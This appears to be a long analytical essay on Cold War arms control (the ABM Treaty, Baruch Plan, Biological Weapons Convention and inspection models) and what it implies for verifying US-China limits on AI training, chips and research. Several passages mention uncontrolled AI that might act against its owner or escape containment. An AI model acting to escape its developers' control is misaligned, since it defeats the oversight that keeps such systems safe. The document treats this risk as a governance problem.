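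By August 1971 Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites. He was asking for them because the administration had already requested the money and the sites put pressure on Moscow. The treaty adopted the Soviet position of September 1971, although in April 1972 the Soviet Union had briefly asked for an extra missile-field site to make up for having fewer launchers in each field.

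This explanation accounts for both the timing and the low ceiling. American negotiators first proposed tight limits in April 1970, eight months after the Senate vote. But the explanation does not show why Soviet leaders, who faced no legislative opposition, also wanted limits.

### What each side expected to lose

Soviet fear of American technology fills part of that gap. The Soviet Union had been the first to deploy an ABM system, but Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics, computers and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better one. Soviet negotiators seem to have feared this. They pressed for limits on ABMs throughout the talks while resisting American terms on offensive missiles, and Cameron describes ABMs as the area of greatest Soviet concern. Semenov's warning about thin defences also makes most sense as a description of Safeguard.

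Yet Moscow resisted a ban on future kinds of ABM for months, though it should have been eager for one if it mainly feared American inventions. In November 1971 a Soviet negotiator, Aleksander Shchukin, objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the treaty uncertain, and he later asked why the two sides should forbid new components that did the same job more cheaply. Moscow accepted the American approach only in January 1972. It may have resisted to protect work in its own laboratories. The evidence about Soviet motives comes mostly from American documents, so any account of them is less certain than the account of Nixon's.

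*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) explains the treaty in more competitive terms. Governments sometimes use arms control to limit weapons in which they expect to fall behind, while leaving themselves free to build those in which they are ahead. Laird and Packard wanted a large American ABM system, and they came to support strict limits only when they saw that Congress would not pay for it. A treaty would then at least stop the Soviet Union from building a large system of its own.

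Their later behaviour is the best evidence for this. In the summer of 1970, a Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites at missile fields, and they regretted the limits they had just supported. They first sought four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. Later they wanted thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while Moscow kept its single site. Even Nixon considered this excessive. They also helped keep the right to test ABMs and the clause allowing withdrawal, which Soviet negotiators and some American officials considered unnecessary.

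The White House used similar reasoning in preparing to defend the agreements. Its *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) advised speakers to say that Safeguard would be limited in any case, that the agreements affected no current American offensive programme, and that the Soviet Union was in full production of both kinds of weapon. The speakers had to win over conservatives, so they had reason to exaggerate how little the United States was giving up. But the claims are consistent with what Laird and Packard said before there was a treaty to defend.

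Maurer's explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Packard supported restrictions on future ABM systems against the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his support may have been decisive. That is odd for someone who expected American technology to win, though Nixon did leave room for research on land-based lasers because his administration was interested in them. Maurer thinks the treaty succeeded because officials who wanted permanent stability and officials who wanted a temporary pause could both support it, and he does not claim that advantage was its only purpose.

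### Why the treaty left out multiple warheads

MIRVs provide the clearest test of how far fear explains the treaty. They exposed the same two governments to the threat of nuclear war in the same years as ABMs. By the logic of mutual vulnerability, the two governments had at least as much reason to limit MIRVs as ABMs.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece. An attacker must use at least one missile to destroy one of its rival's, so it gains nothing. If each missile carries three warheads, 334 missiles could aim one warhead at each of the 1,000 enemy missiles and leave the attacker with 666. Both sides then have a reason to fire first.

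Some American agencies wanted to ban MIRVs in 1969. Kissinger objected that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads for retaliation. His concern was American strength, and the United States was ahead. When the agreements were signed, the administration argued that the country would keep its lead in warheads, with about 3,200 MIRVs in 1977. Laird insisted on this kind of modernisation, and the administration also continued with a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber.

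The main public argument for MIRVs had been that they could get through Soviet defences. The ABM Treaty removed most of the need to do so, and Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that it reduced "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The United States kept deploying MIRVs anyway. According to Cameron, one reason was that American leaders thought a technological lead would reassure their allies in Europe. He also cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that some officials hoped to use the new weapons to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war, which means those officials had not accepted vulnerability as permanent.

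The difficulty of verification might also explain the omission. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot count the warheads inside the missile, so a limit on MIRVs would have been harder to check than a limit on ABM sites. This can't be the whole explanation, since Kissinger's objection in 1969 was that the United States needed the warheads.

### Summits and elections

Political calendars explain why the two leaders signed in May 1972 better than either fear or technology does. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his foreign policy. He could not find a way out of Vietnam, his approach to China had stalled, and the arms talks were making no progress. Cameron argues that the White House sped up the talks because it needed a breakthrough on at least one issue.

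Kissinger negotiated secretly with Dobrynin, partly so that Nixon would get the credit. When Semenov raised a possible ABM deal with Smith through the official channel in May 1971, Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin to complain that Nixon would take it "as a personal affront", and he used the quarrel to settle the last details. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would negotiate an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive weapons. A year later Nixon signed the result at a Moscow summit, less than six months before he stood for re-election.

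Moscow also had political reasons. Its missile force had nearly caught up with the American one, and Cameron quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Soviet leaders wanted to turn this strength into diplomatic prestige. A freeze in 1967 would have left the Soviet Union well behind, but the freeze in 1972 left it level or ahead in launchers.

A deadline can speed up an agreement without determining its terms. This one may explain why the limits on offensive weapons were temporary, since those were harder to settle, but negotiators kept bargaining over ABM sites for another year after the May 1971 announcement. Once concluded, the treaty did not depend on good relations, since it outlived détente, which broke down around the end of the 1970s.

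### What satellites could see

The ABM negotiations avoided the dispute over inspectors that had helped to defeat a comprehensive test ban, because an ABM system needs launchers and very large radars at fixed places, which the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph from space. When the negotiators limited testing to existing ranges, the Soviet delegation would not officially name its range at Sary Shagan, but said both sides knew the current sites well.

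Several of the treaty's terms make sense only as ways to help each side monitor the other. The treaty banned mobile launchers, which are harder to count than fixed ones. It allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edges, facing outwards, where they would be less useful for directing a defence of the interior. American officials worried that a country with too many large radars could add interceptors quickly and complete a national defence before its rival could respond. Limiting the radars therefore gave each side more warning, which the models of repeated play suggest is as important as detection.

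Ease of verification did not determine the treaty's terms. Maurer points out that a complete ban would have been easier to check, because any ABM site or test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. Satellites probably made the treaty possible, since neither government had accepted inspectors in a comparable case, but that does not explain why either government wanted it.

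### From two sites to withdrawal

In 1974 the two governments signed a protocol that cut the number of ABM sites each could have from two to one. Congress would not pay for a site at Washington, and the Soviet Union had no interest in defending a missile field, so each country gave up a site it did not plan to build. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site and the United States kept one in North Dakota, which Congress voted to close almost as soon as it became operational in 1975. Burr describes this as the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own initiative.

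For the rest of the Cold War, the United States had less defence than the treaty allowed. It held back because the system seemed a poor use of money, as the explanations based on cost and Congress predict. The treaty mattered more in the 1980s, when President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative revived hopes of a large defence based partly in space. His administration claimed that the treaty permitted more testing than earlier governments had thought. But the new technology was not ready, and the treaty survived.

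By the late 1990s, many American officials thought missile defense technology was ready for serious testing, and they worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia had wanted to keep the treaty.

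Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural end of the plan that Laird and Packard had supported, in which the treaty would hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. Russia and the United States could still destroy each other in 2001, so if mutual vulnerability were enough to sustain the treaty, both should have stayed in it. A defender of that explanation could answer that, with the Cold War over, Americans feared a Russian attack less than they had feared a Soviet one. If so, the treaty ended partly because that fear had faded, and fear had done more to sustain it than Maurer allows. The Bush administration's description of the treaty as a relic of the Cold War fits either view.

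### How much fear explains

Fear of nuclear war was probably necessary for the ABM Treaty. It gave scientists the argument that defences would worsen the arms race, senators a reason to vote against Safeguard, and Moscow a reason to worry about a defence that might one day support a first strike. If the two countries had not been able to destroy each other, few people would have objected to a weapon meant to protect cities.

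The same fear did not produce talks in 1967, when Kosygin put them off, or limits on MIRVs in 1972. ABMs were different because neither side expected to gain much from a race. Soviet leaders thought American technology might beat them, the Pentagon thought Congress would refuse the money, and experts in both countries doubted that the interceptors would work. Each government also feared being overtaken, and in this case a treaty relieved that fear. Satellites let both sides check compliance without inspectors, and a summit gave them a deadline. Fear of the weapons was one cause of the treaty, but it had a large effect only where these other conditions were present.

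The treaty can guide limits on AI only if Washington and Beijing find a kind of AI development in which both expect to gain little by winning. Each would also need to see whether the other was pursuing it, early enough to respond. A shared fear of losing control could help them find it by persuading both that a particular kind of system would probably harm its owner as well. But if one of them believes that it leads in the most dangerous systems and needs them for its security, it will have a reason to leave them out of an agreement, the same reason the United States had for leaving out MIRVs.

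## The wider arms-control record: when shared fear brought no working limits

The hotline, the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty are well known because they succeeded, so they can't show how often frightened rivals fail to limit a dangerous technology. Suppose rivals shared a grave fear 20 times but agreed on limits only three times. Someone who studied only those three cases would find fear behind every agreement and might conclude that fear leads to limits, although 17 times it didn't. A fair test must also include cases in which governments were afraid and no working limits followed.

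Such cases may well be the majority. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call arms control "exceedingly rare historically", but they measure the cost of its absence and do not count failures. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Calculating a failure rate would require a list of every occasion on which rivals could have limited their arms, including those on which nobody suggested it.

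### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many influential people thought the new weapons threatened human survival. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, told its members to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". But he also warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

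Baruch wanted control first and disarmament afterwards. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and control the world's uranium. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what it was for. Violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. Speed mattered because Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

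The United States would wait until this system was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and shared its knowledge with the authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Harry Truman refused to give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, explains that the United States was also rapidly demobilising its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

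Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reports that he wanted governments to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violations. A committee would study how to prevent harmful uses, and the veto would stay. He acknowledged the danger in the full title of his text, the UN's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which refers to the use of atomic energy "for the purpose of mass destruction".

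Each country's plan would have exposed the other country first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, but that could not remove the imbalance entirely, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was destroyed.

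The Soviet Union later moved formally closer to the American position on verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Joseph Stalin's files, reports that in October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

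Neither government may have been willing to accept any order. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They also find that support for international control could be cynical; a government loses nothing by making a generous offer it expects its rival to refuse.

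The two governments were also afraid of different things. Stalin had reason to fear the American bomb, and he could counter that threat by building his own. Uncontrolled AI might act against its owner, which an atomic bomb doesn't do, so the failure of 1946 is weaker evidence about governments that fear their own technology. But the danger of the bomb was easier to grasp, because atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities, while the accident risks of AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, are subtler and can seem fantastic.

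### Two treaties from the spring of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, less than seven weeks before they signed the ABM Treaty. They and many other countries promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

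The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This small loss of control over a dangerous technology killed Soviet citizens, but it did not persuade the government to stop the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

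The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty too, but could not hide it. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States found the radar by satellite in 1983, before it was finished, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had also suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but understood its scale only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

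So the same two rivals made two agreements in the same spring, and the one whose violations satellites could see held up much better. But observability was not the only difference:

- Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up nothing new in 1972, and there was no American programme for Moscow to bargain away.
- The United States could answer a Soviet missile defence by building its own. It did not want biological weapons, so it could not credibly threaten to respond in kind.
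- A few secret interceptors would have been almost useless against a large attack, while even a small stock of biological weapons could be dangerous.

Secrecy explains how the Soviet programme lasted so long, but not why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons. Comparing two treaties also can't separate the effect of observability from the effects of other differences between them.

Like the Soviet Union, the United States objected to inspection. In 1991, even after learning of the Soviet programme, it opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons. This account comes from a history of the Soviet programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman quote in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

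### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why governments refuse to open up to inspection. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could save the money by agreeing in advance to the outcome the arms race would have produced. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is not enough on its own, because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look. With enough inspection, neither side needs to trust the other.

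Their answer is that inspections can expose a country to attack, which was the problem behind Khrushchev's objection to test-ban inspectors. A visit to a military base might confirm that it contains no banned weapons and also show how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

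A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose that in each round a secret effort to build a weapon takes 1 point from the cheater and has a 10 percent chance of success. Success leaves the cheater 100 points better off than being caught. The temptation to cheat is then 0.1 × 100 − 1, or 9 points.

Suppose also that the agreement saves the two countries a combined 20 points, and that the monitoring country can offer up to all of this as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the effort succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if monitoring detects the effort first. If the chance of detecting an unsuccessful effort is *t*, the cheater's expected loss is at most 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). This reaches 9 when *t* is about 0.39, so monitoring has to detect at least about 39 percent of unsuccessful efforts.

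Now suppose the monitoring country will keep the agreement only if the secrets its inspectors learn are worth no more than 10 points to it. If every 10 percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 2 points, inspection can safely go up to 50 percent, and any level between 39 and 50 percent suits both countries. If they reveal secrets worth 4 points, the safe limit is 25 percent, so no level of inspection is both strict enough and safe enough, even though both countries would be better off with an agreement.

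| What a country can see without help | Danger of admitting inspectors | Result | Coe and Vaynman's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to deter cheating | Irrelevant | Agreement without inspectors | Battleships between the world wars; missile launchers in 1972 |
| Too little | Mild | Agreement with inspectors | Intermediate-range missiles in 1987 |
| Too little | Severe | No agreement | Armies and air forces between the wars; a missile freeze in 1964; Iraq |

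Fear of an arms race makes both requirements easier to meet because it gives both countries more to lose without an agreement. If fear made the race 10 points worse for each country, the savings in the example would double to 40 points, and the necessary chance of detection would fall from 39 to about 17 percent. With still more fear, the countries would need no monitoring. But this depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that a finished weapon becomes known immediately, whereas the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret.

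### From battleships to Iraq

The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s and 1930s without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary". The powers made no such agreement on armies or aircraft, since a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked compliance with such limits, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. It did not want anyone to learn how far its stocks of war material had shrunk, partly because France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

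In 1964, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze that would have required inspectors. They reached an agreement in 1972, after satellites had improved. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves.

The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could visit sensitive American factories too. The two sides settled on continuous monitoring of one production plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, an X-ray scanner could tell a banned missile from a similar permitted one without anyone opening its container. Engineers designed the test to reveal little else, which eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

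No such solution emerged in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence on its own could not confirm the suspension, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

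Inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that hid weapons work and also guarded his life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, and Iraq turned out to have no hidden weapons.

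Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up to inspection and there would have been no war. This assumes that Washington mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes. If it also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, complete openness might not have saved him. The case is also weak evidence about shared fear, because Iraq wanted the weapons. It does show that a government with nothing to hide about weapons may still refuse inspection, and that its rival may take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

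### Objections to the theory

Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an arrangement under which nobody arms. The Biological Weapons Convention did not meet that definition, so it is not a counterexample, even though governments signed it without inspectors or a way for outsiders to see violations. Counting signatures therefore overstates how often rivals limit their weapons.

Two rival explanations of failed arms control are domestic opposition and the wish for an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* stresses the second in the case of the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents mostly worry about cheating, so strict enough inspections would win them over, if those inspections were safe. They add that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement. This second reply is weak when each side expects to win, because no agreement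 can give both sides superiority.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) points to an earlier problem, whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, better inspection would not have saved the Baruch Plan.

Detected violations may also go unpunished. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often ignores violations to protect negotiations and keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk radar partly supports this, since the Soviet Union admitted the violation six years after the radar was discovered. If detected cheating in the example went unpunished half the time, the necessary chance of detection would double to 78 percent.

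Coe and Vaynman also claim that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, enough inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting the weapon. This assumes that the monitoring country can inspect again before a secret effort has much chance of success. If the chance of success in one round were 30 percent, the temptation in the example would be 29 points, and even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater would lose only the 20-point reward. Their result is least reliable for a technology that might advance suddenly.

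The evidence for a trade-off between inspection and security comes largely from officials' statements, and officials can use security as an excuse. By 1987 Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Still, the 1987 treaty became possible only after the leaders stopped believing the generals, so a trade-off can block an agreement even if it is partly imaginary.

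### Cooperation against other countries

Rivals can avoid much of this problem by limiting other countries' weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union did this through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both superpowers had found that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances, so they acted like a cartel and together coerced some countries into compliance. Coercing every country was impractical, so the arrangement also depended on a bargain that most would keep voluntarily.

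Coe and Vaynman find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 30 countries have explored building them, and nine have them today. Cameron sees a similar motive behind Cold War arms control more widely, arguing that the superpowers used it to contain challenges to their dominance that might otherwise have led them into war.

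The superpowers kept competing throughout. As with the 1963 test ban, they sacrificed little. Neither had to give up a lead over the other, and the treaty's inspections were compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons.

The United States and China could make a similar pact to keep the most dangerous AI away from other countries and from criminals. Each would have a reason to honor it even while racing the other. But the pact would do little to prevent a loss of control if the system most likely to escape is one built by the United States or China.

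## Technical studies of what each country can see of the other's AI work

An agreement to keep dangerous AI away from other countries would not limit the American and Chinese projects. To limit those projects, each government would have to know what the other's developers were doing. Some parts of AI development are far easier to observe than others, so how much each government could find out depends on what the limit covers.

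Developers build, or train, an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, often thousands of them in one data centre. They also need algorithms, the methods that determine what the chips calculate. A government checking whether the other is keeping to a limit might want to observe any of the following.

| What to observe | How hard it is | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Easiest | Satellites can photograph them |
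| Newly made AI chips | Fairly easy with the makers' help | Only a few companies can make them |
| Chips already sold | Harder | Records often show the owner but not the location |
| Training runs in a known data centre | Hard | From outside, training resembles other work |
| Use of models inside laboratories | Very hard | It needs no public release |
| Research on algorithms | Hardest | Much of it needs few people and few chips |

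The order of the lower rows is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often each activity escapes notice.

### What outsiders can observe

Satellites can find most large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure a centre's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. A centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers that would look odd on most buildings of its size. In a study by Joshua Clymer, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, and no other open study supports the 10 MW figure. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

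Smaller data centres are much more numerous and use the same kind of cooling equipment as ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures assume that nobody is hiding data centres. A government couldn't be sure of finding a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that its rival was trying to hide, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

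New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory.

However, many chips have already left. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company, but located only 15 percent of the total in specific data centres. It was looking for large centres, so a wider search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips would still have no known owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project.

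Even after one country finds the other's data centre, it may not be able to tell from above whether the centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers declare what their chips are doing, so that inspectors can check the declarations and look for undeclared chips. A company could also run a powerful model inside its laboratory for months without releasing it, which would be just as hard to detect.

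Research on algorithms leaves even less to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Two things make research easier to monitor. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the most capable systems eventually need many more chips. Scher also estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter most to this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But AI systems are taking over more of the work, and they are easier to copy and hide than people are.

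### A limit on training that weakens every year

Governments could limit AI training by capping the number of calculations in a single run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Four proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten set caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The lowest cap comes from the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

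The lower the cap, the smaller the project that could break it. The table shows how long a developer would need to reach each cap, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

| Cap on one run | With 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s | With 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
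| 10²⁷ FLOP | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |

Satellites could do much of the checking for a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because any project likely to break it would need a very large data centre. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would rule out far more of the powerful systems and dangerous training that the higher cap allows, but a project too small for satellites to find reliably could break it within a month. MIRI's draft would therefore require chips to be gathered in monitored facilities, and would monitor groups as small as 16 H100s.

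Any compute cap also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 90,000 H100s and three months. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could get the same capability two years from now with 10,000 H100s in the same three months. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need only 2,500.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means 2.8 times less compute was needed each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A threefold annual reduction is therefore close to the central estimate, and a sixfold reduction is slightly above the range.

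| Yearly reduction in compute | H100s needed after two years | Time until the run needs fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 28,000 | 3 years 9 months |
| 3 times | 10,000 | 2 years |
| 6 times | 2,500 | 1 year 3 months |

The true rate for a hidden project could be slower. Scher cites research suggesting that some of the most important improvements bring different benefits in small and large runs, so a rate measured across the whole field may not apply to a small secret one. A secret project may also lack the best methods. But chips are improving too, and if the electricity needed for each calculation fell by half over two years, the run in the middle row would drop below 10 MW after about 18 months instead of 24.

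Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would have to monitor many more places. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, giving governments time to prepare defences before others could build matching systems.

MIRI's draft forbids some research in order to slow the improvement itself. This could work well if people complied. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of 1.3 each year instead of 3, the run in the example would take more than eight years to shrink to 10,000 H100s. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. The threat of prison might deter companies and university researchers even if inspectors missed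 many violations, but it would do little to stop a project run by the government that was supposed to enforce the ban. The limit on computing power, though easier to check, therefore remains effective only if governments also obey the research ban, which is the hardest to check.

### The dead zone for arms control

Jane Vaynman, who wrote with Andrew Coe about the rarity of arms control, has developed a broader argument with Tristan Volpe for why AI is so hard to limit. In their 2023 article, *Dual Use Deception*, they consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the economy and the armed forces use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need a close look to catch cheating. If the technology is widely used, a close look also exposes many secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead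 zone" for arms control, where the transparency–security trade-off is worst.

A chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in the "dead zone", where inspections would reveal too much for countries to accept them. A program that organises a company's deliveries could also coordinate a swarm of armed drones. According to the chapter, an AI inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would probably fail. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces. AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which would reveal both military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

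Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable without limiting AI. Members could, for example, give military AI separate chips, put verifiable marks in its software or require it to show how it reaches decisions. They would audit one another's military systems and refuse advanced military AI to countries that rejected the rules.

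Companies would join partly to win government contracts and partly to avoid exclusion from important markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion might have cost them $600 million a year. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that political choices have made technologies easier to tell apart in the past. Missiles and space rockets looked much alike in the early 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos while the rockets stood on open launch pads.

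The cartel might calm an arms race, but it would do little about loss of control, because marking military AI would not reveal that a civilian laboratory was training a model it couldn't contain. Members would join mainly to track rival weapons and hold back outsiders, so the cartel could succeed without any shared fear of uncontrollable AI.

Vaynman and Volpe also set the conditions that a cheater's secret lead must be short and bring only a limited advantage, and that the first country to reach AGI must not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the leading powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Governments that expect a decisive advantage from reaching AGI first would not accept these assumptions, and they are the most likely to cheat.

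Katzke and Futerman apply the same two tests and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a limit on all AI would fail. But they argue that a project to build AI far beyond human ability would need the largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work. No such system exists yet, so no economy depends on one. Governments could protect other secrets by keeping the training of such a system out of the data centres that run military AI.

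This is convincing for an exceptionally large new data centre, but less so for an existing one, because companies use the same kind of chips to train models and to serve customers. Katzke and Futerman also concede that the task would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the size of training runs, or if developers could spread a run over many sites. In the example with 90,000 H100s, the first change takes only a few years.

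Vaynman and Volpe probably underestimate how much governments can control AI through the supply of chips. They say AI lacks the specialised factories that let governments control some other technologies, and they cite DeepSeek's success despite American chip export controls. But the most advanced chips come from a handful of specialised factories. DeepSeek's success shows that a country can build good models with fewer or weaker chips, which is mainly a problem for a limit that has to last.

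### Verification tools that exist and tools still to build

The dead zone depends on inspectors having to see secrets to check a claim. Baker and colleagues think technology could remove much of this need. A developer would feed its model, data and code into a sealed computer that both sides had examined. The computer would run an agreed test and release only the result. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. The times below are rough judgements based on the present state of each tool, not forecasts by Baker and colleagues.

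| Layer | What it would do | Present state | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chips did | Basic versions common, strong ones need research | Several years |
| Devices on the network | Compare data passing between chips with the developer's account | Early designs | Years, but could fit existing chips |
| Physical sensors | Compare power use, for example, with the declared work | Needs research and testing | Years, but could fit existing chips |
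| Whistleblower programmes | Reward and protect people who report violations | Precedents in other fields | Months after an agreement |
| Interviews | Question staff about secret work | Precedents in other fields | Months after an agreement |
| National intelligence | Look for hidden projects | In use | Available now |

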